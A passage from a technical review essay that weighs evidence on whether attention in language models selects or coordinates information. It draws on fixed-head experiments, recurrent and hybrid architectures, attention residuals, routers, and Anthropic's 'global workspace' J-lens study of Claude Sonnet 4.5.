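Standard layers may help partly by making training more stable. Another variant scores each position using only that position's own vector, so it can't compare a query with the keys of other tokens. When every layer used this variant, attention scores in the last layers exceeded 1,000 and the model did no better than chance. When it alternated with standard layers, the scores stayed below 10 and average accuracy reached 52.9%. The variant's failure on its own is therefore better evidence of training difficulties than of the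 value of comparing tokens.

Xue and colleagues also removed the odd-numbered layers from the trained mixed models. Without further training, accuracy fell to about chance and WikiText perplexity rose to 20,000 or more. They take this as evidence that the simplified layers contribute to the model's performance. Those layers clearly do something, but the removal apparently took out their MLPs too, so it can't show how much the fixed attention patterns contributed.

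### Fixing a quarter of the heads during training

The mixed models had restricted layers from the start of training. Li and colleagues instead let a model train normally for a while and then fixed some of its heads. Their aim was to save computation, since a head with a fixed pattern doesn't need queries, keys or a softmax. Their method, Selective Attention Freezing, works as follows:

1. Train a standard model to the halfway point.
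2. Run it on a few sample texts and measure how much each head's pattern varies between them.
3. Take the 25% of heads with the least variation and replace their patterns with their averages.
4. Continue training. The fixed heads can still learn what to copy, but not where to read.

The averages are stored in a compact form. The fixed weight that position i gives to position j is

P(i, j) = exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)) / Z(i)

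Here α raises or lowers the weight on each position in the text, ρ does the same for each distance, and Z(i) makes the weights in the row add up to 1. Suppose every α is 0, and ρ is 2 for the previous token and 0 for all other distances. The third position then gives weights of 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107 to the first, second and third tokens, whatever those tokens are. Using this form instead of the full table of averages changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%, so where these heads attend on average depends almost entirely on position and distance.

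Fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77% in models with 124 million parameters, averaged over three training runs, and by 0.51% in a single run of a model with a billion parameters. Fixing half the heads raised it by 2.5% in the smaller models and 2.0% in the larger one.

The timing made little difference as long as enough training remained. Fixing 25% of the heads of a 124-million-parameter model at different stages gave these results:

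| Share of training completed before fixing | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.17% |

Further training therefore removes most of the damage. The immediate damage is greater when the heads are fixed later in training. Fixing them raised perplexity by 2.7% a quarter of the way through training and by 8.0% at the end. This matches what Adler and colleagues found when they averaged the heads in Pythia. Models seem to become dependent on selection as they learn, even in heads that vary relatively little.

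### What the fixed heads were doing

Fixing the attention patterns of a quarter of a model's heads might be harmless simply because those heads contribute very little. Li and colleagues tested this in a separate set of three training runs by removing the same heads entirely halfway through. They also tried fixing the patterns of randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer.

| Change made halfway through training | Perplexity increase, 25% of heads | Perplexity increase, 50% of heads |
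|---|---|---|
| Fix the patterns of the least variable heads | 0.66% | 2.50% |
| Remove those heads | 0.81% | 3.03% |
| Fix the patterns of random heads | 1.28% | 3.63% |

Removing the least variable heads was only slightly worse than fixing their attention patterns, so the information they copied with fixed patterns contributed little. When the two models were trained for the same computing time rather than on the same amount of text, the model without these heads did better, because it was smaller and trained faster. These heads made up a quarter of the total but mattered less in this experiment than that share suggests. Fixing randomly chosen heads instead harmed performance nearly twice as much, which shows that the least variable heads depended less on selection than a typical head.

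In a later experiment, Li and colleagues pruned heads, meaning they removed them permanently. They chose the heads using a criterion adapted from Michel and colleagues (2019), which multiplies each head's output by an adjustable number and measures how sensitive the model's loss is to that number. After 5,000 training steps, they pruned the 25% of heads with the lowest sensitivity and trained for another 2,500 steps. Perplexity was 1.3% higher than in the ordinary model, compared with 1.6% higher when they fixed the least variable heads. In the billion-parameter model, where they made the change halfway through training, fixing did slightly better: perplexity was 0.5% higher with fixing and 0.7% higher with pruning.

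The measure of variability is biased in a way that affects what we can conclude about these heads. It adds up squared differences between patterns, so it gives lower scores to heads that spread their attention widely. If a head puts all its weight on one position in one text and on a different position in the next, the squared differences add up to 2. If another head spreads its weight evenly over 2,000 positions in one text and over 2,000 different positions in the next, they add up to only 0.001, although this head has also moved all its weight.

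The chosen heads did have diffuse attention. They put 19% of their weight on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. They were mostly in the early layers, and they didn't rely on an attention sink, since the first token received about 0.02% of their weight. Diffuseness was only part of the explanation, because among heads in the same layer with similarly diffuse attention, fixing the patterns of the less variable heads still tended to harm the model less.

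The exact pattern hardly mattered for these heads. Li and colleagues compared the average pattern with four alternatives, including one with random preferences for positions and distances. With 25% of the heads fixed, all five patterns raised perplexity by between 0.66% and 0.78%. With half the heads fixed, the differences were larger, and the increase ranged from 2.6% for the average pattern to about 3.3% for the worst alternative. This helps explain why MixiT does so badly, since random patterns matter more when fewer other heads can do the selecting.

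The models with fixed heads also kept their ability to retrieve information, even without selection in a quarter of their heads. Li and colleagues trained them on a task with 8 key-value pairs and tested them on 64 pairs in a text of the same length. The models with 25% of their heads fixed answered 54% correctly, against 26% for ordinary models and 27% to 29% for pruned ones. It is not clear why fixing heads should help. The advantage was much smaller in models whose heads had been fixed earlier, and fixing heads in a model that had already learned the task did not reliably reproduce it. Pruned models did better when only the length of the text increased.

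### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some studies find that fixed attention patterns barely reduce performance, while others find a moderate or severe loss, mainly because the studies restrict different numbers of heads. When a quarter of the heads have fixed patterns, the other three quarters can still select which tokens to draw information from, and the group needed for a particular kind of retrieval may be small, like the 50 retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B. Results from partly restricted models therefore show that selection is concentrated in some of the heads, but the model may still depend on it heavily.

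The studies also differ in whether the fixed patterns are learned. With every head restricted, Xue and colleagues' learned patterns roughly doubled perplexity on WikiText, while MixiT's random patterns increased it by a factor of 2.6. These models differ in size and training data, so the comparison is rough. PAPA makes a cleaner comparison by testing different patterns in the same model. On the task of finding names, RoBERTa scored 0.89 with the averaged patterns of its own heads, and 0.77 when every head used the same pattern, which put less weight on more distant tokens.

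Finished models are damaged partly because they have adapted to their own attention patterns. Fixing 25% of the heads worsened results by 8.2% when done after training, but by less than 1% when enough training remained. Pruning showed a similar difference. One model trained from the start without a quarter of its heads reached a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 23.0 when the same heads were removed two thirds of the way through training. The ordinary models averaged 22.6. A large ablation effect in a finished model may therefore reflect how that model learned a task, and another model might learn the same task without those heads.

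However, training does not remove the problem when every pattern is fixed. MixiT and the models of Xue and colleagues had their restrictions from the first training step, and they still failed at tasks that require finding a particular item in the text. These tasks themselves therefore require selection, at least for models of this size. The selection claim is well supported for retrieval and for predicting ordinary text, but not for every head or task.

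These studies provide less evidence about the largest models. The largest model trained with fixed heads had about a billion parameters, and none with all its patterns fixed had more than about 500 million. Hassid and colleagues' result suggests that stronger models may depend more on selection, but larger models also have more heads and can do without more of them.

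## Language models that use little or no attention

Models with fixed attention patterns have attention layers but cannot use them to select information according to the text, and they fail at retrieval. Recurrent models have no attention layers, but many can still select what they keep and read according to the text. If these models retrieve as well as transformers do, retrieval needs selection but not softmax attention.

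### A memory of fixed size

While generating text, a transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier token in what engineers call the KV cache. This memory grows with the text, and so does the work of producing each new token. A linear recurrent model instead keeps a state S, a table of numbers whose size never changes. At each token t it updates the state and then reads from it:

Sₜ = γₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜqₜ

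The query q, key k and value v come from the current token's vector, as in an attention head. Adding the product vkᵀ to the state stores the value under its key, and multiplying the state by q reads out the values stored under keys similar to q. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older entries fade. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the update for Mamba-2, a widely used state-space model. Mamba-2 computes γ afresh at each token, so how quickly older entries fade depends on the text.

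Suppose each value is a single number, each key has two numbers and γ is 1, so the state is a row of two numbers. The model has stored 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1). The state is therefore (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns exactly 5. The next token has the value 10 and the key (0.6, 0.8). The update adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), which makes the state (11, 11). The same query now returns 11 instead of 5.

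The error arises because the new key overlaps with the old ones, which is unavoidable once there are more keys than dimensions. The output is a sum of the three values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Here the weights are 1, 0 and 0.6, so the output is 5 + 0 + 6 = 11. A softmax head could multiply the same three scores by 10 and exponentiate them. The best match would then get 98.2% of the weight, and the output would be 5.09. A transformer can sharpen the weights in this way because it keeps the three key-value pairs separate, whereas the recurrent model has already added them together.

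Some newer models use the delta rule, which first reads what the state already holds under the new key and then writes only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

In the example, the state (5, 3) returns 5.4 for the new key. With β set to 1, the model adds 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8), and the state becomes (7.76, 6.68). The new key now returns exactly 10. The query (1, 0) returns 7.76, so the older entry is still wrong, but by less. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes Kimi Delta Attention, a recent design from Moonshot AI, which combines this rule with a gate that lets each channel of the state fade at its own rate.

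The size of a model's state limits how much text it can copy, whatever its update rule. Copying 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 requires storing about 17,000 bits. If the state holds fewer bits than that, at least two different texts must leave the model in the same state, and it will copy at least one of them incorrectly.

### Copying and recall

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) summarises two early comparisons that found this weakness in practice. Simran Arora and colleagues (2023) compared attention with gated convolutions, another way of mixing tokens, and found that most of the performance gap came from associative recall, which means returning the item that appeared with a given one earlier in the text. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) showed in theory and experiments that state-space models have difficulty copying text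 exactly.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested newer designs by training 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, ranging from purely recurrent models to hybrids with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. In the larger models, average accuracy on six ordinary language benchmarks mostly stayed between 55% and 57% regardless of the ratio of recurrent to attention layers, compared with 54.8% for the transformer.

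Recall depended much more on attention. On RULER, a set of tests that includes retrieval and following chains of references, purely recurrent models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.35 and the transformer about 0.42. Raising the share of attention layers from one per 24 recurrent layers to one per three nearly doubled recall, and most designs then scored close to the transformer or above it.

Adding attention layers did not help every design. RetNet, whose forgetting rate γ is the same for every text and position, had near-zero recall even in hybrids. Gated DeltaNet and HGRN-2, which adjust their forgetting rates to the text, beat the transformer by 2 to 5 percentage points at their best ratios of recurrent to attention layers. Retrieval in a hybrid therefore seems to depend on what the recurrent layers preserve as well as on the attention layers. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation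 by removing individual parts of a design, and their texts were at most 4,096 tokens long.

### How much attention developers keep

Developers have chosen quite different ratios for their hybrids:

| Model | Other token-mixing layers per attention layer |
|---|---|
| StripedHyena (7 billion parameters) | 1 |
| RecurrentGemma (2 and 9 billion) | 2, with attention limited to nearby tokens |
| Kimi Linear (48 billion) | 3 |
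| Mamba-2-Hybrid (8 billion) | 4 |
| Zamba2-7B | 6 |
| MiniMax-01 (about 400 billion) | 6 to 7 |
| Jamba | 7 |

According to Wang and colleagues, developers who varied the ratio of recurrent to attention layers often chose the one that gave the lowest loss. Loss mostly reflects how well a model predicts short texts, and it changes little once a model has a few attention layers. The choice of a 7 to 1 ratio is therefore weak evidence that more attention would not improve recall. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six recurrent layers per attention layer, which shrinks the KV cache by a factor of four to seven.

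The position of the attention layers matters too. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), which considers how to convert a trained transformer into a hybrid, warns that replacing the wrong attention layers can damage retrieval even if the same number are kept. This would make sense if retrieval depended on a few heads in particular layers.

### Gathering and aggregating

Bick and colleagues asked whether recurrent models retrieve differently from transformers or use the same method less well. They started with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must both know the right option and find the letter that belongs to it.

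Llama-3.1-8B answers multiple-choice questions in two steps. In layer 16, a gather head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. In layer 17, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads from those line breaks and gives the most weight to the one after the right option.

To isolate this mechanism, Bick and colleagues removed all layers after layer 17 and all but one head in each of layers 16 and 17. The pruned model scored 66.3% on MMLU, but its average on six knowledge benchmarks was 39%, compared with about 69% for the full model. Disabling the gather head then reduced MMLU accuracy to 24.4%, and disabling the aggregate head reduced it to 25.6%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the knowledge score did not change.

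The full model depends less on the two heads than these figures suggest, because the pruning had already removed possible backups. On a task with 20 key-value pairs, the full model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

A recurrent model has no attention weights, but its output is a weighted sum of earlier values, so researchers can calculate those weights and plot them as a pattern. Bick and colleagues found gather and aggregate heads in two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. The patterns were blurrier than Llama's, because gather heads also read from neighbouring options and aggregate heads read from tokens around the line breaks. The pruned Llama needed only one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

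Finding the mechanism in Llamba is weak evidence that the two architectures learn the same solution, because Llamba's developers trained it to imitate Llama. Falcon-Mamba was not trained to imitate another model, so finding the mechanism there is more informative. Falcon-Mamba also has no MLP layers.

Bick and colleagues then disabled the heads that mattered most for key-value retrieval in complete models. Disabling 30 heads in each had these effects:

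| Model | MMLU | Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | Knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, transformer | 68.1% → 38.7% | 90.8% → 74.0% | 68.5% → 64.4% |
| Llamba-8B, recurrent | 60.7% → 58.1% | 20.0% → 18.1% | 69.1% → 68.2% |
| Zamba2-7B, hybrid | 65.1% → 54.0% | 91.7% → 43.7% | 70.6% → 67.3% |

They attribute Llamba's small losses to the way it spreads retrieval across many weaker heads, which fits the MMLU result. But Llamba scored only 20% on SWDE when intact, so it had few points to lose there. The paper's claim that Llamba keeps over 95% of its performance is also too generous, since its SWDE score fell by nearly a tenth and its perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 4.1 to 7.4.

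The format of a question can affect how much the heads matter. Removing the same 30 heads lowered Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 54.9% to 47.9%. On a conversational version of those questions, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 53.6%. Both versions require the same knowledge, so most of the additional drop probably comes from impaired retrieval.

Hybrid models seem to learn to aggregate information in their attention layers. Bick and colleagues stopped nine of Zamba2-7B's attention heads from reading anything at the last token and left all its recurrent layers unchanged. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%.

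Another experiment added attention heads to a recurrent model. Bick and colleagues first trained each of the model's layers separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama, then put the layers together. The combined model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks but only 33% on MMLU. Replacing one recurrent head in layer 17 with Llama's attention head raised MMLU accuracy to 44%, and replacing a second raised it to 50%. Replacing most other layers had little effect or lowered accuracy. But the finished Llamba model reaches 60.7% without any attention, so recurrent layers can learn to do much of what these attention heads do if they are trained together.

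Bick and colleagues cite a study by Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2025) that found different mechanisms in the two architectures. Transformers retrieved by associating keys with values, while state-space models retrieved the answer directly. Bick and colleagues think these results differ from their own because the models in that study had at most three layers and learned synthetic tasks. If so, large language models tend to learn to gather and aggregate, but smaller models can retrieve without doing so.

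### Attention over layers

Researchers have also added new kinds of routing to models that keep their attention layers. *Attention Residuals* (2026), from the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, replaces the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted average:

hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢₗ vᵢ, with αᵢₗ proportional to exp(wₗ · norm(vᵢ))

Here vᵢ is the output of layer i, with the embedding as v₀, and norm scales it to a standard length. The vector wₗ, which acts as layer l's query, is learned in training and then stays the same for every text, but the weights α still vary because the outputs do. The formula moves no information between tokens. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the same vector vᵢ both determines its own weight and supplies the content, whereas an ordinary attention head has separate QK and OV circuits for these two functions.

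The Kimi Team compared several ways of combining earlier outputs in a model that uses 436 million parameters per token:

| What each layer receives | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.766 |
| Learned weights that ignore the text | 1.749 |
| Attention with a fixed query | 1.737 |
| Attention with a query that depends on the text | 1.731 |

Attention with a fixed query lowered the loss by 0.029, and learned weights that do not vary with the text achieved nearly 60% of that gain. These results suggest that selecting among layers helps, but that much of the benefit comes from letting layers weight earlier outputs unequally. The paper emphasises a comparison with DenseFormer, an earlier method that also uses fixed weights and had a loss of 1.767. On that comparison alone, selection would seem to account for the entire improvement.

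A version that groups layers into blocks to use fewer resources matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. In the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear hybrid, it raised accuracy on MMLU from 73.5% to 74.6% and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.9% to 44.4%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro stayed at 52.2%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from another developer, reports similar gains, with the block version reducing loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

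In the Kimi Team's models, attention layers drew on a wide range of earlier layers, while MLP layers relied more on recent ones. The team considers this consistent with attention routing information across layers and MLP layers working locally. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) found that the inputs to attention layers in a 10-billion-parameter model also drew on a wide range of earlier layers.

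Like ordinary attention patterns, these weights can be a poor guide to which sources matter most to the model's output. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) removed one source at a time from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as it answered key-value questions. The MLP layers gave 60% of their weight to the block in progress and 23% to the embedding. Yet removing the embedding from their input lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 6.38, while removing the block in progress lowered it by only 1.25. The most recently completed block received about 9% of the weight, and removing it made no detectable difference. The experiment used one trained model and 200 synthetic prompts, so other models may use their layers differently.

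Choosing which earlier results a layer receives is closer to coordination than moving content between tokens is. But lowering loss by 0.029 reduces perplexity by only about 3%, so ordinary transformers evidently work quite well with a plain sum of those results.

### A router that filters the heads

Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, makes a much stronger claim for a separate coordinating mechanism. Each attention head learns four directions of length 1, and a small MLP in each layer, the router, computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction. The head's output o then becomes

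o′ = o − Σₖ rₖ (o · dₖ) dₖ

Here dₖ is a direction and rₖ is its weight. If the output is (3, 4) and the only direction is (1, 0), a weight of 1 changes the output to (0, 4), and a weight of 0.5 changes it to (1.5, 4). The router removes part of a head's output without changing which positions the head attends to.

Taylor trained one such model with 433 million parameters and tested it on induction:

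| Condition | Induction accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 93.4% |
| Three induction heads removed | 92.5% |
| Control heads removed | 86.6% |
| All routers switched off | 0.0% |

Taylor concludes that the heads are replaceable, unlike the mechanism that coordinates them. The comparison is unfair because switching off the routers changes the output of all 144 heads, while the other test removes only three. Removing the control heads also did more damage than removing the three supposed induction heads, so those three may not have done most of the induction.

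Switching a router off is also a drastic change. The average weight was above 0.5 in every layer, so setting it to 0 sends later layers a lot of content they normally don't receive. On the prompt "The capital of France is", switching the routers off reduced the probability of "Paris" from 0.0012 to almost zero, while setting every weight to 0.5 reduced it only to 0.0008. Some filtering was therefore necessary for this prompt, but it did not need to vary much with the text.

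Taylor found something similar when switching off one layer's router at a time. Switching off layer 9's router raised perplexity the most, from 15.0 to 57.6, although that layer's weights varied the least between kinds of text. A nearly constant filter can be essential to a trained model even if it doesn't coordinate anything.

Results on ordinary text give some evidence that the weights need to vary. The best single fixed weight for every direction gave a perplexity of 3,575, compared with 15.0 for the intact model. But the paper also reports that switching off all the routers raised the loss by 3.87, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 720. The two results are hard to reconcile, because switching off the routers is itself a fixed setting, with every weight at 0. The two measurements may have used different texts.

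More seriously, the paper defines the router's input as an average over the whole text, including tokens the model has yet to predict. If the code does the same, some information about those tokens could leak into the predictions. The routed model had 31% to 56% lower perplexity than the ordinary one but did no better on multiple-choice benchmarks, and its advantage was greatest in the first ten positions of a text. Taylor attributes that pattern to the averaging, which discards information about position, but a leak could also produce it. With or without a leak, the average carries a little information between tokens without attention, so the transport claim does not strictly hold for this design.

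### Selecting without softmax

Results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, distinguish the effect of removing attention from the effect of removing content-based selection. Xue and colleagues' models almost always failed the test when every attention pattern was fixed. Wang and colleagues' purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet, with 340 million parameters, scored 34.8%, compared with 35.3% for their transformer. The two studies used different training data, but the result within each is clear. Using earlier words to predict the last one seems to require content-based selection, and softmax attention is only one way to provide it.

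Softmax attention works especially well when a text contains many details and the question comes at the end. A recurrent model has to compress the text before reaching the question, whereas a transformer can still read from any earlier token. This explains why adding a few attention layers improves recall so much while scores on ordinary language barely change.

The selection claim therefore holds for transformers, but recurrent layers can also perform this function. The coordination claim loses some support, because a model without softmax attention layers to organise its processing can match a transformer on ordinary language benchmarks, at least at the sizes Wang and colleagues tested.

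## Whether shared internal representations do the organising instead

The strongest rival to the coordination claim is that a small set of representations that many parts of the network can read may coordinate the model's flexible processing, while attention only moves content between tokens. Two findings suggest this possibility. Recurrent models can select information without softmax attention, and the experiments on Claude and GPT-2 show that where heads attend depends on the contents of the residual streams.

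The best evidence that shared internal representations do the organising comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July. The idea of a global workspace comes from a theory of the human brain. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it for speech, planning and unfamiliar tasks, while routine processing continues outside the workspace.

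### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model could put into words. They asked which words a model becomes more likely to say, now or later in the text, after a slight change to the residual stream. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the stream at position t in layer ℓ, and h(final, t′) is the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that records how a small change in each number of the first vector affects each number of the second. This matrix is averaged over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Multiplying the average by the matrix that produces the logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, called a Jacobian lens (J-lens) vector. Comparing these vectors with an actual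 stream gives the J-lens readout, a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters because a direction can promote a word in only one text. Suppose moving one unit along direction A raises the logit of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, while direction B raises it by 4 in the first and lowers it by 4 in the second. The averages are 2 for A and 0 for B, so the lens associates only A with "spider".

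There are more J-lens vectors than numbers in the stream, so some combination of them can reproduce almost any stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through, they contain abstract concepts that often persist over several tokens. In the last few layers, they switch to the word the model is about to produce. It is unclear whether the early layers contain no such concepts or the lens fails to read them.

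In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream. Yet the next MLP layer's output is up to about ten times as large for a J-lens vector as for a random direction. The directions that individual neurons write do not produce this larger output.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to these patterns as to ordinary ones. Another measure in the paper shows a more modest effect. In the middle layers, 60–65% of neurons matched a J-lens vector more closely than any direction from a neighbouring layer's neurons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

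### Swapping and removing the contents

Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" component of the streams for an "ant" component, the answer became "6". The same kind of swap produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions.

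The J-space seems to matter more here than other representations of the same concept. A related experiment used a vector for each intermediate concept, built without the lens and split into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part, which accounted for only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the change was prevented from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

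The model can also use one representation to answer several questions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Across all the country questions, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded. At the same strength, all 48 swaps of number words failed, so either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

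An arithmetic example comes closest to showing coordination. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers, along with the word "doubled". Replacing 21 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 133 (63 × 2 + 7), and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed it to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). The second swap changed the operation the model performed. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space.

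Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, over layer ranges of different sizes. They kept the vectors for words that the intact model predicted as likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero under the heaviest version. Translation, analogies, summaries, trivia questions and sonnets fell well below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Sentiment classification, grammar judgements, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps.

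They interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will fall on which side. The trivia questions and MMLU both test knowledge, for example, and only the trivia scores dropped. Another possible division, between choosing or copying an answer from the prompt and producing a new one, doesn't fit all the results either, because ordinary text prediction produces new words and was mostly preserved.

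The spared tasks also limit how much processing the J-space can organise. Sonnet 4.5 answers MMLU questions without most of its J-space, while Bick and colleagues found that a pruned Llama model needed particular attention heads to answer them. The two models differ, but the results suggest that a task can depend on selection by attention without depending on the J-space.

### What the paper shows about attention

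Gurnee and colleagues searched the middle layers for heads whose OV circuits pass on J-lens vectors strongly and without mixing them up. They call the top 1% broadcast heads, and tested them by setting their outputs to zero:

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads from the same layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens words that stay in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
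| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Injected concepts that the model reports (54% when intact) | 9% | slightly above 54% |

In the last test, the researchers added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" to the residual streams over the user's message, then asked the model what thought it detected. Attention must carry the concept from the message to the answer. The new finding is that much of this transfer depends on a few attention heads.

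The heads in this experiment were chosen for what they copy, so the results don't show why they attend to one position rather than another. A separate analysis of the weights partly addresses this. J-lens vectors interact strongly with the value and output matrices of attention heads, and more weakly, though still above chance, with the query and key matrices. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that attention mainly moves J-space content, and that the signals that determine where heads attend are less closely aligned with it.

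This fits the rival view's claim that attention transports information. It gives less support to the claim that the J-space directs attention, because other information in the streams may direct it more. MLP layers could still translate J-space content into the signals that attention heads respond to.

The one clear example of J-lens words on the query and key side is a head that attends from British spellings such as "colour" and "labour" back to the names of Commonwealth countries. Its query matrix responds to exactly such spellings. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the head helps the model infer a speaker's nationality, but they describe this as speculation.

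The paper does not identify what puts a concept into the J-space. In one experiment, the model read the same passage after two different questions. When asked for the next word, the model correctly gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readouts. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the readouts at three positions in the passage. Attention must have brought information from the question to those positions. The heads might have selected which information to bring, or they might have brought the whole question in much the same way both times, with the MLP layers responding to the difference between the questions.

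The paper also reports no test of whether a J-space swap works by changing attention patterns. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" in the stream switched the operation, but the experiment did not hold attention patterns fixed. It is therefore not a fair test of the coordination claim, although the result looks like evidence against it.

Gurnee and colleagues also computed a version of the lens with attention patterns held fixed, which ignores any effect a change has on where heads attend. It recovered intermediate concepts about as well as the standard version, and removing its vectors sometimes affected the output more than removing the standard ones. The lens can therefore find these vectors without accounting for changes in attention patterns, though the model may still need such changes to use them.

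### Dehaene and Naccache's objections

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery a landmark but point out several differences from the brain. They discussed drafts with one of the paper's authors in May and June, and his team replied mainly by adding experiments.

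Their first objection was that the draft had not shown ignition, the all-or-nothing step in which a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers a sudden, widespread response in the brain or fades away. The team then blended the embeddings of two country names and gave the model the mixtures. In early layers, the stream reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was close to the representation of one country or the other and switched abruptly as the proportions changed.

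This is good evidence of a threshold, but not of one unique to the J-space, because the rest of the stream became almost as decisive a few layers later.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The team responded by testing the model on lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held about six of them across all its layers and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared in the J-space within the first few items, before the model had read most of them. The 25 vectors may therefore often represent one general idea.

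Contents competed less than the theory might suggest. When the model was told to think about two concepts, they appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A concept and a sum interfered with each other more. They appeared together at 9% of the relevant tokens, compared with 29% in a control, and the answer to the sum reached the top of the readout in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the sum to do.

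The two remaining objections concern differences from the brain's workspace, which is supposed to have its own neurons and to sustain its activity through feedback loops. The J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model, and a transformer has no loops within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache consider the lack of dedicated units largely irrelevant for machines. Both they and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that successive layers, and the text a model writes and then rereads, may partly serve the same purpose as feedback loops.

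The lack of dedicated units matters for the comparison with attention. The J-space is only part of what the residual stream holds. Even if it determines what the model does next, some head or MLP layer has to write the right contents into it.

### What organising would require

So far, "organise" has covered both the contents that influence everything else and whatever determines which contents do so. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl's account of human attention in *Structuring Mind* (2017) helps to separate the two.

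When you listen to a friend at a party, you may also hear music, feel a sore foot and wonder about the last train. Watzl argues that such mental states stand in a priority structure, with some taking priority over others, and that attention is the activity of regulating this structure. Attending to your friend means keeping your hearing of her voice at the top. If your foot starts to hurt badly, all the same states may continue in a different order. The order can change because of an intention or because of how salient one of the states is.

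This standard is demanding because the order of priority has to cover what is going on across the whole mind, and something has to maintain or change that order as aims and circumstances change. A component can be indispensable, or pass on an order of priority that something else has set, without meeting this standard.

An attention head has some of the right features for organising information processing. Its softmax ranks positions against one another, and the ranking depends on a query computed from the model's current state, much as a person's attention depends on what they are trying to do. Some heads also change how other heads rank positions. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads lower the name-mover heads' attention to the repeated name, which is a simple form of regulation.

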